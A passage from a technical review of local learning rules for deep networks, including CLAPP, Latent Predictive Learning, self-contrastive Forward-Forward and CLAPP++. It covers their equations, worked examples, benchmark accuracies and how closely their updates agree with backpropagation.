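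A network can resemble the brain and still classify images poorly, so these fits do not settle whether the deeper layers help classification. The closest test froze some of the early layers after PCA and trained the rest with labels on miniImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet. Freezing up to five layers reduced accuracy only slightly, whereas freezing five random layers reduced it a lot. Five layers of local learning therefore make a good foundation for supervised training. No test froze six or more layers or fitted a linear probe to each layer, so there is no such evidence for the upper half of the stack. Passi and colleagues state that efficient coding alone is not sufficient and that strong classification still needs supervision.

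More data may not change this. In preliminary tests, networks trained on 50,000 or 100,000 images predicted brain responses about as well as those trained on 10,000. This is an advantage in a model of an animal that learns from little experience, but it also suggests that the method soon stops benefiting from more images.

### Rectified Spectral Units and the fly's eye

The network that Qin and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 preserves a different part of the input: whatever helps to predict what comes next. Each unit takes a window of recent input, $p_t$, and the method compares it with the window that follows, $f_t$. A standard technique called canonical correlation analysis finds the weighted sum of the past that correlates best with some weighted sum of the future, then the next best, and so on. Let $C_{pp}$, $C_{ff}$ and $C_{fp}$ be the covariances within the past,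 within the future and between the two. The weights come from the singular vectors $v_i$ of

$$C_{ff}^{-1/2}\, C_{fp}\, C_{pp}^{-1/2}$$

and the output of a Rectified Spectral Unit is

$$z_i = \max\!\big(0,\; v_i^{T} C_{pp}^{-1/2}\, p_t\big)$$

For Gaussian signals, the top few of these projections (before the cut at zero) preserve as much information about the future as any equal number of linear projections can.

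Qin and colleagues trained two layers on photographs that slid past a row of simulated light sensors, then compared the result with the fruit fly's visual system. In the first layer, where each unit takes input from one pixel, two kinds of filter emerged. One averages recent brightness, like the fly's L3 neurons, and the other responds to changes in brightness, like its L1 and L2 neurons. A second-layer unit, which takes input from three neighbouring pixels, learned to respond more strongly to motion in one direction than in the other, like the fly's T4 cells. Most of its connections had the same sign as the corresponding connections in the fly.

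Here the second layer does compute something new, the direction in which an edge is moving. This can't be determined from one pixel's history, so the network had to learn to compare pixels, and it did so without supervision about motion. However, the training images moved in only one direction, and only the second-best projection was selective for direction. The best one responded equally to both directions. A three-layer successor from the same group learns from motion in both directions.

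Qin and colleagues report no image-classification results, so the network's depth is evidence about flies but not yet about accuracy. They leave open whether the approach extends to deeper networks. They also call their algorithm "potentially local", because local rules exist for related forms of canonical correlation analysis but they have not yet adapted those rules to the version that relates past and future.

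### VisNet and its 2026 extension

VisNet is an older model of the brain's object-recognition pathway, associated with the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls. It has four layers of competing Hebbian units. Its original learning rule relied on recent activity, so that successive views of an object would come to excite the same units. The 2026 version by Fatan Serj and colleagues, which reached 80.1% on CIFAR-10, does without that rule and adds several others. One of them belongs with the methods in this section:

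$$\Delta W_{ij} \propto y_i\,\Big(x_j - \sum_k W_{kj}\, y_k\Big)$$

The sum is the layer's reconstruction of its own input, so each unit learns from the part of the input that the layer as a whole failed to reproduce. Apart from a decay term, this is the many-unit form of Oja's rule, which finds the principal subspace. Fatan Serj and colleagues class the rule as local to each synapse, but it uses the weights of other units, as Sanger's rule does, so "layer-local" is more accurate.

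With ordinary Hebbian learning, one set of edge filters and no extra modules, the network scored 71.0%. The finished system scored about nine points higher, a gain that came from the other rules, filters at several spatial frequencies, a memory module, feedback and a side branch. Removing the reconstruction rule from the finished system lowered the score by 4.2 points. Removing the anti-Hebbian rule as well lowered it by 8.5 points in total, which would leave 71.6%.

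Fatan Serj and colleagues also built the system up piece by piece, and those results are hard to reconcile with the removals. The network reached 79.0% before they added either rule and only 79.4% with both. Perhaps the finished system depends on the two rules in a way that the simpler version does not. Until someone explains the difference, it would be unwise to credit the nine points to any particular rule.

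The contribution of depth is even less clear. The probe uses 384 features from the fourth layer and 128 from the side branch, which takes its input from the second. Fatan Serj and colleagues do not report accuracy for individual layers or for networks with fewer than four layers. When they let the classifier's gradient train the features too, accuracy rose by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on CIFAR-100. That gradient also carried label information to the features, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from coordinating the layers.

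## Layers trained by prediction and contrast

Similarity matching preserves the similarities in the input, whether or not they help to tell a cat from a truck. A layer can also learn from information about which inputs belong together. Two successive views of a dog differ in nearly every pixel but show the same animal, so a layer that responds to both in the same way has probably learned something more useful than brightness or the position of an edge. Self-supervised learning makes this an objective by training the features of two related inputs to match, or one set to predict the other. SimCLR applies such an objective only at the top of a network, whereas the rules in this section apply one to every layer separately.

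### Collapse

Matching has a trivial solution. If a layer gives the same output for every image, related inputs match perfectly and the features are useless. Researchers call this representational collapse. A single linear unit shows why learning heads there. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two related inputs, and let $D$ be the average of $(x-x')(x-x')^{T}$. Gradient descent on half the squared difference between the two responses gives the average update

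$$\Delta w = -\eta\, D\, w$$

This is the plain Hebbian rule with its sign reversed, applied to differences between related inputs instead of the inputs themselves. The plain rule makes weights grow without bound. Reversing the sign makes them shrink in every direction in which related inputs differ. Related inputs from photographs differ in nearly every direction, so the weights go to zero.

In a milder failure called dimensional collapse, the units stay active but all produce the same output, so a layer of 500 units provides no more information than one unit.

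Collapse is worse in a stack of separately trained layers than in a network with one loss at the top. Later layers receive only the collapsed layer's output, and they send back no error signal that could correct it, so each layer needs its own protection. Contrastive rules prevent collapse using negative examples, which are pairs of unrelated inputs whose features should differ. Non-contrastive rules work without negative examples. Some reward variance in each unit's output and penalise correlation between units. Others predict one set of features from another through an extra network and use the error to update only the predicting side.

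### CLAPP: one pair at a time

CLAPP (Contrastive, Local And Predictive Plasticity) is the best-known contrastive rule for single layers. Illing, Ventura and colleagues introduced it in *Local plasticity rules can learn deep representations using self-supervised contrastive predictions* (2020). CLAPP simplifies contrastive predictive coding (CPC), in which a network predicts its features for the next input and has to pick out the true next input from many unrelated ones.

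CPC is still implausible as a rule for synapses when it is split into separate layers, because its gradient contains the difference between a unit's activity for the true input and a weighted average of its activities for all the negatives. The unit would have to transmit that difference as well as its ordinary activity, and the brain would have to replay the negatives from memory. CLAPP classifies one input at a time, by whether it still shows the same thing as the previous input, instead of picking the true input out from the negatives.

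Let $c$ be the layer's activity a moment ago and $z$ its activity now. A matrix $B$ of connections within the layer turns $c$ into a prediction of $z$, and the score measures how well the two agree:

$$u = z^{T} B\, c$$

A signal $y$ reaches the whole network. It is $+1$ if the gaze has stayed on the same object and $-1$ if it has jumped to a new one. The layer's loss is a hinge loss, which is zero once the score is on the right side by a margin of 1:

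$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\; 1 - y\,u)$$

Suppose $z = (1, 0)$, $c = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $B$ is the identity matrix. The score is 0.5. For a matching pair the loss is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, because the score has the right sign but is too small. For a non-matching pair it is $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$. Gradient descent changes $B$ by

$$\Delta B = \eta\, y\, z\, c^{T} = \eta\, y \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

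which is a Hebbian product of present and past activity with a sign that depends on $y$. With $\eta = 0.2$, one step has this effect:

| | Loss before | $B$ after one step | Score after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pair | 0.5 | (1.1, 0.1; 0, 1) | 0.6 |
| Non-matching pair | 1.5 | (0.9, −0.1; 0, 1) | 0.4 |

Only the top row of $B$ changes, because only the first unit of $z$ is active. If the activities stayed fixed, the matching score would reach 1 after five such steps and the non-matching score would reach −1 after fifteen. The loss would then be zero and learning would stop.

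The weight from input $i$ to unit $j$ follows from the same loss:

$$\Delta W_{ji} = \underbrace{\gamma}_{\text{broadcast}}\cdot\underbrace{(Bc)_j}_{\text{prediction}}\cdot\underbrace{\sigma'(a_j)\,x_i}_{\text{Hebbian term}}$$

The factor $\gamma$ equals $\eta y$ while the loss is above zero and 0 once the loss reaches zero. The middle factor is the prediction for this unit, computed from the layer's past activity. Illing and colleagues place it in the apical dendrites, where in their model it affects learning but not the unit's output. The Hebbian term combines the input's activity with the slope of the unit's response. For a rectifier, that slope is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is silent.

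In the example, $Bc = (0.5, 0.5)$, so both units receive the same prediction. A matching pair increases the first unit's weight from each active input $i$ by $0.5\,\eta\, x_i$, and a non-matching pair decreases it by the same amount. We assume the second unit's summed input is below zero, so it is silent and its weights don't change.

The other half of the gradient adjusts the weights according to the earlier response $c$. Computing it would require sending $z$ backwards through $B$, which would bring back weight transport. CLAPP therefore learns a separate return matrix. This matrix and $B$ change by the same products of activities, so they come to mirror each other. Using the separate matrix lowers accuracy by about 0.1 points, while leaving out this half of the update lowers it by about 2 points.

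### How CLAPP stacks

Illing and colleagues trained six convolutional layers, with 128 channels in the first and 1,024 in the last, on the unlabelled images of STL-10. They cut each image into overlapping patches and presented them in order from top to bottom, to imitate an eye moving down the picture. At each step, the next patch had a 50% chance of coming from a different image, to imitate a jump of the gaze.

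Probe accuracy rises from layer to layer and levels off at layers 5 and 6, with 73.6% at layer 5. In the same network with random weights, accuracy falls in the upper layers, and the reported score is 21.8%. In another control, each layer was trained greedily with labels and its own small classifier. Its accuracy stops rising at layer 4 and ends at 66.3%.

CLAPP therefore passes both tests for a useful hierarchy. It beats its random-weight baseline by about 50 points, compared with SoftHebb's 8-point lead on STL-10, but mainly because CLAPP's baseline is weak. Random weights in SoftHebb's architecture reach 68.2% on the same dataset, only five points below the trained CLAPP network. The control with labels could learn only from STL-10's small labelled set. The way CLAPP's accuracy changes with depth is therefore better evidence than the accuracy it reaches.

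The image patches that most excited single units also changed with depth. They were gratings and plain colours in the first layer, grass and parts of vehicles in the third, and specific things in the last, such as a wheel touching the road. The random network showed no such progression.

Illing and colleagues then restored the features of CPC that CLAPP gives up, to find out what each one was worth.

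| Training method, same six-layer network | STL-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| CPC, end to end | 81.1 |
| Hinge loss, end to end | 80.3 |
| Hinge loss, end to end, one input at a time | 79.1 |
| Hinge loss in each layer, many negatives at once | 75.0 |
| CLAPP (hinge loss in each layer, one input at a time) | 73.6 |
| Supervised, end to end | 73.2 |

Using the yes-or-no question lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point, and seeing one input at a time lowers it by a little over one. Stopping gradients between layers lowers it by about five. Layer-wise Greedy InfoMax, the version of CPC with a separate loss on each layer, has about as large a drop. Most of the accuracy lost to the biological constraints therefore comes from separating the layers, and CLAPP++, a 2026 extension, aims to reduce this drop. Taking the prediction from the layer above instead of the same layer did not help,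 and with many negatives at once it lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 72.4%.

On UCF-101, a collection of short videos of human actions, layers trained separately scored 41.6%, compared with 36.1% for end-to-end training with the same loss. The frames in these videos form a real sequence. However, the layers needed many negatives at once, and the strictly one-at-a-time version would have taken too long to train.

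An automated search has not found rules that let separately trained layers match backpropagation either. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) reports a search for layer-local rules for a three-layer network on a self-supervised version of MNIST. The average loss was 17.1 with the discovered rules, 5.5 with backpropagation, and 22.5 when only the last layer was trained and the other two kept their starting weights. The discovered rules therefore achieved about a third of the reduction in loss that backpropagation gets from training the lower layers, on a task much easier than STL-10.

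### Latent Predictive Learning: no negatives

Halvagal and Zenke (2023), in *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations*, get rid of the negatives and of the switching sign that comes with them. In their rule, Latent Predictive Learning (LPL), ordinary Hebbian learning prevents collapse. For one unit with activity $z$, the weight from input $j$ changes by

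$$\Delta w_j = \eta\, x_j\, \sigma'(a)\Big[\underbrace{-(z_t - z_{t-1})}_{\text{predictive}} + \underbrace{\frac{\lambda}{s^2}\,(z_t - \bar z)}_{\text{Hebbian}}\Big]$$

where $\bar z$ and $s^2$ are running estimates of the mean and variance of the unit's activity. The predictive term pulls the response back towards what it was a moment ago. The Hebbian term pushes it away from its average, much like the sliding threshold of Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro.

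If a unit's response rises from 1.0 to 1.4, its average response is 0.8 and $\lambda = 1$, the predictive term is −0.4 and the Hebbian term is $0.6/s^2$. With a variance $s^2$ of 0.5, the Hebbian term is 1.2, the sum is +0.8 and the active synapses strengthen. With a variance of 3, the Hebbian term is 0.2, the sum is −0.2 and they weaken. The push to vary is therefore strong for a unit that is about to go silent and weak for one that already varies a lot. When Halvagal and Zenke removed the division by the variance, activity either collapsed or grew uncontrollably.

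For a linear unit, the two forces are the shrinking $-Dw$ that causes collapse and the growing $+Cw$ of the plain Hebbian rule. If the inputs have the same statistics forwards and backwards in time, the unit settles on the direction that maximises

$$\frac{w^{T} C\, w}{w^{T} D\, w}$$

that is, the direction with the most variance overall compared with the variance from one moment to the next. The two-input example used for Oja's rule had a variance of 4 along $(1,1)$ and 2 along $(1,-1)$. Suppose that the variation along $(1,1)$ is noise, drawn afresh at each step, so that the difference between successive inputs has a variance of 8. Suppose also that the value along $(1,-1)$ depends on the object in view and changes slowly, with a difference variance of 0.4. The ratios are then 0.5 and 5. Oja's rule learns the noise and LPL learns the object.

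Halvagal and Zenke simulated nearly this situation, using two clusters of points with adjustable noise perpendicular to the line between them. Oja's rule switched to the noise direction as soon as the noise had the larger variance, but LPL still separated the clusters over a wide range of noise levels.

A layer needs a third term that penalises correlated activity between units, because otherwise they would all learn the same slow feature. Halvagal and Zenke applied the three terms to each layer of a deep convolutional network, without passing gradients between layers. In place of successive inputs, they used two copies of the same STL-10 image, each cropped, blurred and recoloured differently. They then removed one term at a time.

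| Version, trained layer by layer | STL-10 accuracy | Effective number of dimensions | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 63.2% | About 15 | Normal |
| No predictive term | 27.0% | About 50 | Normal |
| No Hebbian term | Close to chance | About 1 | Silent |
| No decorrelation term | Below raw pixels | About 1 | Active |

Without the Hebbian term, the layers collapse completely, and without decorrelation they collapse to one dimension. Without the predictive term, they avoid both kinds of collapse and have the most varied features of all, but accuracy rises only over the early layers and then falls below the 31.6% that a linear classifier gets from raw pixels. When Halvagal and Zenke kept every term but shuffled the images so that successive inputs were unrelated, accuracy followed much the same curve. With all the terms and correctly paired images, it rose for six layers and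 stayed high. Evidently, for a stack to improve with depth, its layers need information about which inputs belong together as well as varied features.

LPL's accuracies are low. On CIFAR-10 it reached 59.4%, less than the 63.9% that Journé and colleagues measured for a single convolutional layer with random weights. The main comparison for LPL uses raw pixels as its baseline and does not include an untrained network. End-to-end training on the LPL objective gave 72.5% on STL-10 and 70.4% on CIFAR-10, so training the layers separately lowered accuracy by 9 to 11 points, about twice the drop for CLAPP. On STL-10, LPL did no better than raw pixels unless each channel was averaged over the whole image before the loss was computed. Halvagal and Zenke suspect this is because units in the early layers receive input from too small a part of these larger images.

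### Forward-Forward and its self-contrastive version

Geoffrey Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm of 2022 uses contrast without comparing features at all. Each layer computes a single number for an input, its "goodness", which is the sum or mean of the squared activities. The layer learns to give high goodness to real inputs (positives) and low goodness to fake ones (negatives). With a threshold $\theta$ and the logistic function $s(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the loss is

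$$\mathcal{L} = -\log s(G^{+} - \theta) \;-\; \log s(\theta - G^{-})$$

Training takes two forward passes, and nothing travels backwards between layers.

Forward-Forward divides a layer's activities by their length before passing them on. Otherwise the next layer could separate positive from negative inputs by length alone and would learn nothing new, which is the reason *Self-adaptive forward-forward network for anomaly detection and medical image analysis* gives for the step. Suppose a positive input produces the activities (3, 4), with a goodness (sum of squares) of 25, and a negative one produces (0.3, 0.4), with a goodness of 0.25. After the division, both become (0.6, 0.8), and the next layer has to find some other difference between positives and negatives.

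With labels, it is easy to make negative examples by attaching wrong labels to real images. *Training convolutional neural networks with the Forward–Forward Algorithm* develops that approach. To make them without labels, Hinton merged two handwritten digits through a mask, producing images with realistic strokes that were not digits. This worked on MNIST but did not work well on photographs.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, proposed a recipe that works for any data. A positive is an image paired with itself, and a negative is an image paired with a random other one. Both halves of a pair pass through the same weights, so pairing amounts to adding:

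$$\text{positive: } W(x + x) \qquad\qquad \text{negative: } W(x + x')$$

A layer can do part of this task without learning. If its units are linear and its inputs average zero, the mean goodness is proportional to $4\,\mathbb{E}|Wx|^2$ for positives and $2\,\mathbb{E}|Wx|^2$ for negatives, because unrelated images partly cancel. Positives therefore have twice the mean goodness of negatives, whatever the weights are. The gap between the two means is proportional to the variance of the layer's output, so a rule that only widened this gap would be plain Hebbian learning again and would find principal components. Anything beyond that must come from the rectifier and from the loss, which concentrates learning on the pairs that the layer still gets wrong.

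Chen and colleagues explain the benefit geometrically. If each class forms a cluster, the sum of two images from different classes lies midway between the doubled clusters, and lowering goodness there pushes neighbouring clusters apart. The layer has no labels, though, so on CIFAR-10 about one negative in ten combines two images of the same class. Positives also carry less information than in CLAPP or LPL, because pairing an image with itself doesn't show which changes leave an object the same.

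The image networks largely follow SoftHebb's design, including its channel counts on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 and the triangle code between layers. A penalty keeps the goodness of positive examples from growing without limit.

| Accuracy (%) | Layers trained one after another | All layers trained together |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.75 | 80.60 |
| STL-10 | 77.30 | 77.14 |

On Tiny ImageNet, a network with five narrower layers reached 35.67%.

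These numbers are very close to SoftHebb's 80.3% and 76.2%, and the comparison slightly favours SPHeRe. Its classifier uses all three layers on CIFAR-10 and the top two on STL-10. Using the fourth layer alone would lower the STL-10 result by about a point, to about 76.3%, practically the same as SoftHebb's, although SPHeRe's classifier receives fewer input values (38,400 against 221,184). On Tiny ImageNet, SPHeRe's 40.3% is clearly higher, in a wider network.

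Each point on the published CIFAR-10 depth curve adds a layer's features to those of the layers below it, so the rise is only weak evidence that depth helped. Chen and colleagues do not report results with random weights for the image networks, but they do for a recurrent network on recordings of spoken digits. That network scored 80.8% with random hidden weights, 90.3% after self-contrastive training and 96.0% with backpropagation, so self-contrastive training clearly improved on random weights in that case.

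### Layers that move while others learn

When all the layers train at once, each layer has to learn from inputs that change whenever the layer below learns. Chen and colleagues argue that normalisation removes this problem. A learning step on input $x$ changes the weights of unit $j$ by $\kappa\, y_j\, x$ for some number $\kappa$, so the unit's response to $x$ becomes $y_j(1 + \kappa|x|^2)$. Every unit's response is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels when the vector of responses is divided by its length. The cancellation is exact only for $x$ itself. The response to another input $v$ changes by $\kappa\, y_j\, x^{T}v$, which in general alters the pattern of responses across units as well as the vector's length.

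Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, analyse how the remaining drift can affect deep residual networks, whose layers each add a small correction to the previous layer's output. They prove that the layers' average loss falls quickly towards a floor that training might not get below. The proof gives only an upper bound on the floor, so the true floor could be much lower. Training the self-contrastive network one layer at a time, which avoids the drift altogether, gained only about 0.15 points, so the drift has almost no effect over three or four layers.

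They also show that the features of any two images become more similar with depth, until in the limit a classifier cannot tell any images apart. Negatives in each layer's loss do not prevent this slow collapse, and goodness does not reveal it because it measures only how strongly a layer responds. *Stochastic Forward-Forward Learning through Representational Dimensionality Compression* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the sum of squares with a measure based on the effective number of dimensions of the layer's fluctuating activity.

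### Stacked recurrent prediction

LPL asks a unit to change as little as possible from one moment to the next, which suits the identity of an object but throws away its motion. Mohammadi, Halvagal and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding neural circuit principles for representation learning through joint-embedding predictive architectures*, want a circuit to keep both. Their recurrent predictive learning (RPL) has three parts. An encoder without memory turns the current video frame into features $z_t$. A recurrent network, the integrator, combines these over time into a state $c_t$. A predictor $f$ then uses the state to forecast the encoder's later output, and the system learns by reducing the error

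$$e_{t+\Delta} = z_{t+\Delta} - f(c_t)$$

The gradient does not pass into the target $z_{t+\Delta}$, and the loss has no negative examples or explicit variance term. The one-sided gradient, a predictor that learns faster than the encoder, and normalisation layers that spread the features well from the start together prevent collapse.

What the network learns depends heavily on the prediction target. Mohammadi and colleagues trained the network on 5.7 hours of synthetic video in which one of eight cartoon animals drifts, turns and bounces off the walls. With the error above, a linear readout could recover the animal's identity, position, velocity and orientation nearly as well as from a network trained with labels. When the predictor had to match its own later output instead, the readout could still recover identity and position, but mostly not velocity or orientation. Predicting the later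 state $c_{t+\Delta}$ gave intermediate results, and its disadvantage grew as the researchers added noise and blank frames. They suspect that with this target the integrator can satisfy the objective by generating a predictable signal that has little to do with the input.

In the stacked version, each level has its own prediction circuit and no gradient passes down to the level below. Gradients still pass from the predictor through the integrator into the encoder of the same level, so updating a synapse requires considerably more information than in CLAPP or LPL. The upper levels appear to learn more abstract properties of the scene. When a reviewer asked why they do not just repeat what the lower levels have learned, Mohammadi and colleagues answered in their published reply that it is probably because units higher up cover more of the image and receive richer input. Both are properties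 of the architecture, so random weights would benefit from them too.

The preprint appeared in May 2026 in the journal eLife, whose editors called the idea valuable but the evidence incomplete. The synthetic motion is very predictable, and on real video of mice the circuit recovered little about movement, with its readout explaining about 8% of the variance. Mohammadi and colleagues reply that the mice hardly moved and that a network trained with labels explained only 19%. They evaluate the model against brain recordings rather than on STL-10 or CIFAR-10, so its levels cannot yet be compared with those of CLAPP or SoftHebb.

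### Who supplies the pairs?

Unlike plain Hebbian learning, the rules in this section need something to arrange the inputs or to mark them.

| Rule | Inputs that should match | Inputs that should differ | Other signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAPP | Neighbouring patches of one image | Patches of different images | Whether the gaze has jumped; whether the layer's score was wrong |
| LPL | Altered copies of an image, or video frames | None | The unit's own mean and variance; activity of the rest of the layer |
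| Self-contrastive Forward-Forward | An image and itself | An image and a random other | Whether the input is positive or negative |
| Stacked RPL | Past and future video frames | None | A separate prediction error for each feature |

In most of the simulations, experimenters supply all of this. The usual reply is that an animal can get it from ordinary vision, because views a fifth of a second apart usually show the same object and views a minute apart usually don't. *Biologically Plausible Training Mechanisms for Self-Supervised Learning in Deep Networks* argues that, for contrastive learning in general, both kinds of pair seem easy to obtain from the regular flow of visual input.

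Illing and colleagues explain how the brain might produce the broadcast signal that CLAPP needs. The brain commands its own rapid eye movements, called saccades, and strong activity tied to them appears throughout the visual pathway, so a network-wide signal that the gaze has jumped is quite plausible. A signal that the layer's score was wrong is harder to explain, because some circuit would have to multiply each unit's activity by its prediction and add up the results over the whole layer. Illing and colleagues sketch a circuit in which neurons burst when prediction and input coincide and another cell sums the bursts, but they have not tested it. Halvagal and Zenke also object that the sign of learning would have to flip within moments at every synapse, and nobody knows whether the brain can do this.

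An experiment that Halvagal and Zenke use to support LPL raises a further difficulty for CLAPP. In 2008, Li and DiCarlo showed monkeys an object away from the centre of gaze and, at one position, swapped it for a different object while the eyes were moving towards it. Neurons that had preferred the original object gradually lost or even reversed that preference at the swapped position but kept it elsewhere. A network trained with LPL reproduced these changes. The cortex had apparently learned to treat the views before and after a saccade as the same thing, whereas in CLAPP a saccade marks views that should differ. CLAPP's signal could instead stand only for eye movements to a new object, but some part of the brain would then already have to know that the object is new, which is much of what the layers are supposed to learn.

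LPL needs no such signal, and it tolerates some unrelated successive inputs. It still worked in the two-cluster simulation when a minority of successive inputs came from different clusters, and it also learned from synthetic videos in which the scene sometimes changed abruptly. Its weak point is decorrelation, which requires each unit to take account of the activity of all the others in its layer. Halvagal and Zenke propose that inhibitory neurons with plastic synapses do this. They showed that it can work in a small network of 100 excitatory and 25 inhibitory spiking neurons, but the image networks used the mathematical penalty instead. The STL-10 experiment had the best depth curve, but it did not have the most natural input, because its image pairs came from artificial cropping and recolouring.

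Inputs like those of self-contrastive Forward-Forward are harder to find in nature. Ordinary scenes don't superimpose two unrelated images on the retina, and every layer still needs a signal for whether to raise or lower its goodness. Neither is an obstacle on the chips Chen and colleagues are designing for, because a device can store one earlier input, add it to the current one and set a flag.

RPL takes its pairs directly from video, but it is unclear how a neural circuit would implement it. A reviewer pointed out that Mohammadi and colleagues had not said what in the brain corresponds to the one-sided gradient. They answered that the balance between excitation and inhibition might carry the error for each feature, but they do not model how. They also leave to future work how the recurrent connections could learn from errors that arrive several steps later.

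## How closely local updates can match backpropagation

Stopping the gradients between layers lowered CLAPP's accuracy on STL-10 by about five points, more than any other change Illing and colleagues made for biological plausibility. Wu and colleagues compared a layer's local update with the one backpropagation would make. They found a special case in which the two are identical, then modified CLAPP to bring ordinary networks closer to that case. The new rule, CLAPP++, scores about as well as end-to-end training of the same six-layer network on three small image datasets.

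### A network in which the two updates are identical

Wu and colleagues start by writing several contrastive rules in one form. As in CLAPP, layer $l$ compares its activity with a reference $c_l$ through a matrix $B_l$. If $z_l$ is the activity for an input that matches the reference and $\tilde z_l$ the activity for one that does not, the layer's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_l = f\big(z_l^{T}B_l c_l\big) + f\big(-\tilde z_l^{T}B_l c_l\big)$$

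where $f$ is a decreasing function, so the loss rewards a high score for the match and a low one for the mismatch. CLAPP learns $B_l$ and uses $f(x) = \max(0, 1-x)$. Forward-Forward fits the same form if $B_l$ is the identity matrix and each input serves as its own reference, because the score is then the sum of squared activities, or goodness. End-to-end training applies this loss only at the top layer, $N$, and backpropagates it.

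The theorem applies to linear networks whose weight matrices are all square with orthonormal rows, so that $W^{T}W = I$. Such a matrix can rotate or reflect a vector of activities but preserves lengths and angles. The theorem also requires each $B_l$ to be either the identity matrix or the matrix that minimises its layer's loss. Under these conditions, the gradient of each layer's own loss with respect to that layer's weights equals the gradient that backpropagation would propagate from the top of the network.

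For the identity case, the proof takes a few lines. Multiply together all the weight matrices above layer $l$ to get $R = W_N \cdots W_{l+1}$, so that $z_N = R z_l$ and $c_N = R c_l$. In the product

$$R^{T}R = W_{l+1}^{T}\cdots W_N^{T}\,W_N\cdots W_{l+1}$$

the two innermost matrices cancel, then the next two, and so on until only $I$ is left. The score at the top is therefore the same as the score at layer $l$:

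$$z_N^{T}c_N = z_l^{T}R^{T}R\,c_l = z_l^{T}c_l$$

Equal scores give the same slope $f'$. Backpropagation multiplies the top layer's gradient, $f' c_N$, by $R^{T}$ on the way down, which gives $f' R^{T}R\,c_l = f' c_l$, the gradient of the local loss. Both methods then multiply this gradient by the activity of the layer below to get the weight change. The same argument applies to the mismatched input.

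If each layer learns its own lateral connections $B_l$, it can reproduce the effect of all the layers above it by setting $B_l = R^{T}B_N R$. Wu and colleagues add a small penalty on the size of $B_l$ and require $f$ to be convex, which guarantees a single best matrix. Rotations do not change a matrix's size, so the best $B_l$ must be $R^{T}B_N R$, where $B_N$ is the best matrix for the top layer.

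The theorem covers only linear networks, where extra layers don't help a linear probe. It also covers only a single update, because that update usually leaves the weights slightly non-orthonormal. The identity case describes Forward-Forward without the division by length between layers. Wu and colleagues could not extend the proof to include that step, so they built on CLAPP instead. The theorem is mainly useful for showing which departures from the ideal case cause the mismatch with backpropagation.

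### Why early layers match worst

In the identity case, the local gradient points along $c_l$ and the backpropagated gradient points along $R^{T}R\,c_l$. They agree as long as $R^{T}R$ is the identity, but each additional layer between $l$ and the top adds another way for this condition to fail.

The usual measure of agreement between two updates is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose a layer of two units has the reference $(0.5, 0.5)$, and each layer above it doubles the first unit's activity and copies the second's.

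| Layers above | Local direction | Backpropagated direction | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) | 0.86 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (8, 0.5) | 0.75 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | (32, 0.5) | 0.72 |

The local update treats both units as equally important, while backpropagation concentrates on the one that later layers amplify.

Nonlinear units cause a different kind of mismatch. On its way down, backpropagation multiplies the error by the slope of every unit it passes, so no error gets through a rectifier that was silent. Each image switches a different set of units off, so in effect each image has its own $R$. A single matrix $B_l$ cannot match them all. (Rules that send the output error straight to each hidden layer lack these switches too, and they fail on artificial data built as a hierarchy.)

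Local updates stop matching backpropagation's when layers narrow, because narrowing layers discard information. Backpropagation never adjusts a layer along a direction that the layers above discard, but a local loss doesn't take those layers into account, so it can still adjust the layer along that direction. This matters for convolutional networks even though they usually gain channels with depth. In the network that Wu and colleagues used for STL-10, channels grow from 128 to 1,024, but pooling cuts the total number of values from about 1.2 million after the first layer to about 37,000 after the last.

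Wu and colleagues checked the theorem in a linear network with six layers of 128 units, using patches of MNIST digits. With every condition in place, the cosine similarity was 1 at every layer. They then replaced the orthonormal weights with ordinary random ones, added rectifiers, or fixed $B_l$ at random values. Each change lowered the similarity, most of all in the early layers. *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen-Pollack Feedback Alignment* (2026) reports the same pattern for a different method, in which learned connections carry the output error directly to every layer. The updates from this method matched backpropagation less closely in layers farther from the output.

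### Using the top layer as the reference

The first repair addresses the narrowing. Each layer compares its activity with the top layer's response to the other copy of the image, instead of with its own response, so $c_l$ becomes $c_N$ for every $l$. Information that the network discards on the way up then no longer affects the reference. Wu and colleagues prove that this update is always at least as close to backpropagation's as the original one in a narrowing linear network with orthonormal rows, a linear f and one input at a time.

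With a linear $f$, one can work out the best $B_l$ by hand. Write $d = z_l - \tilde z_l$ for the difference between the matching and the mismatched response. Up to a constant, the layer's activity for the matching input should then change by $d\,|c_l|^2$ under the original rule, by $d\,|Rc_l|^2$ with the top layer as the reference, and by $R^{T}R\,d\,|Rc_l|^2$ under backpropagation. For two units that feed a single unit, which copies the first and ignores the second, with $d = (1, 1)$ and $c_l = (0.5, 0.5)$, the results are:

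| Rule | Change in the layer's activity | Squared distance from backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | (0.25, 0) | 0 |
| Reference from the same layer | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3125 |
| Reference from the top layer | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.0625 |

The top-layer reference shortens the update without changing its direction, and half of the layer's update still goes to a unit that nothing above it uses. For a single input, then, the proof concerns only the update's length. The direction can improve when many inputs share one $B_l$, because each input's update becomes a blend of the differences for all the inputs, weighted by how similar their references are. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, which used batches of images and layers that halved in width from 128 units to 4, cosine similarity did rise.

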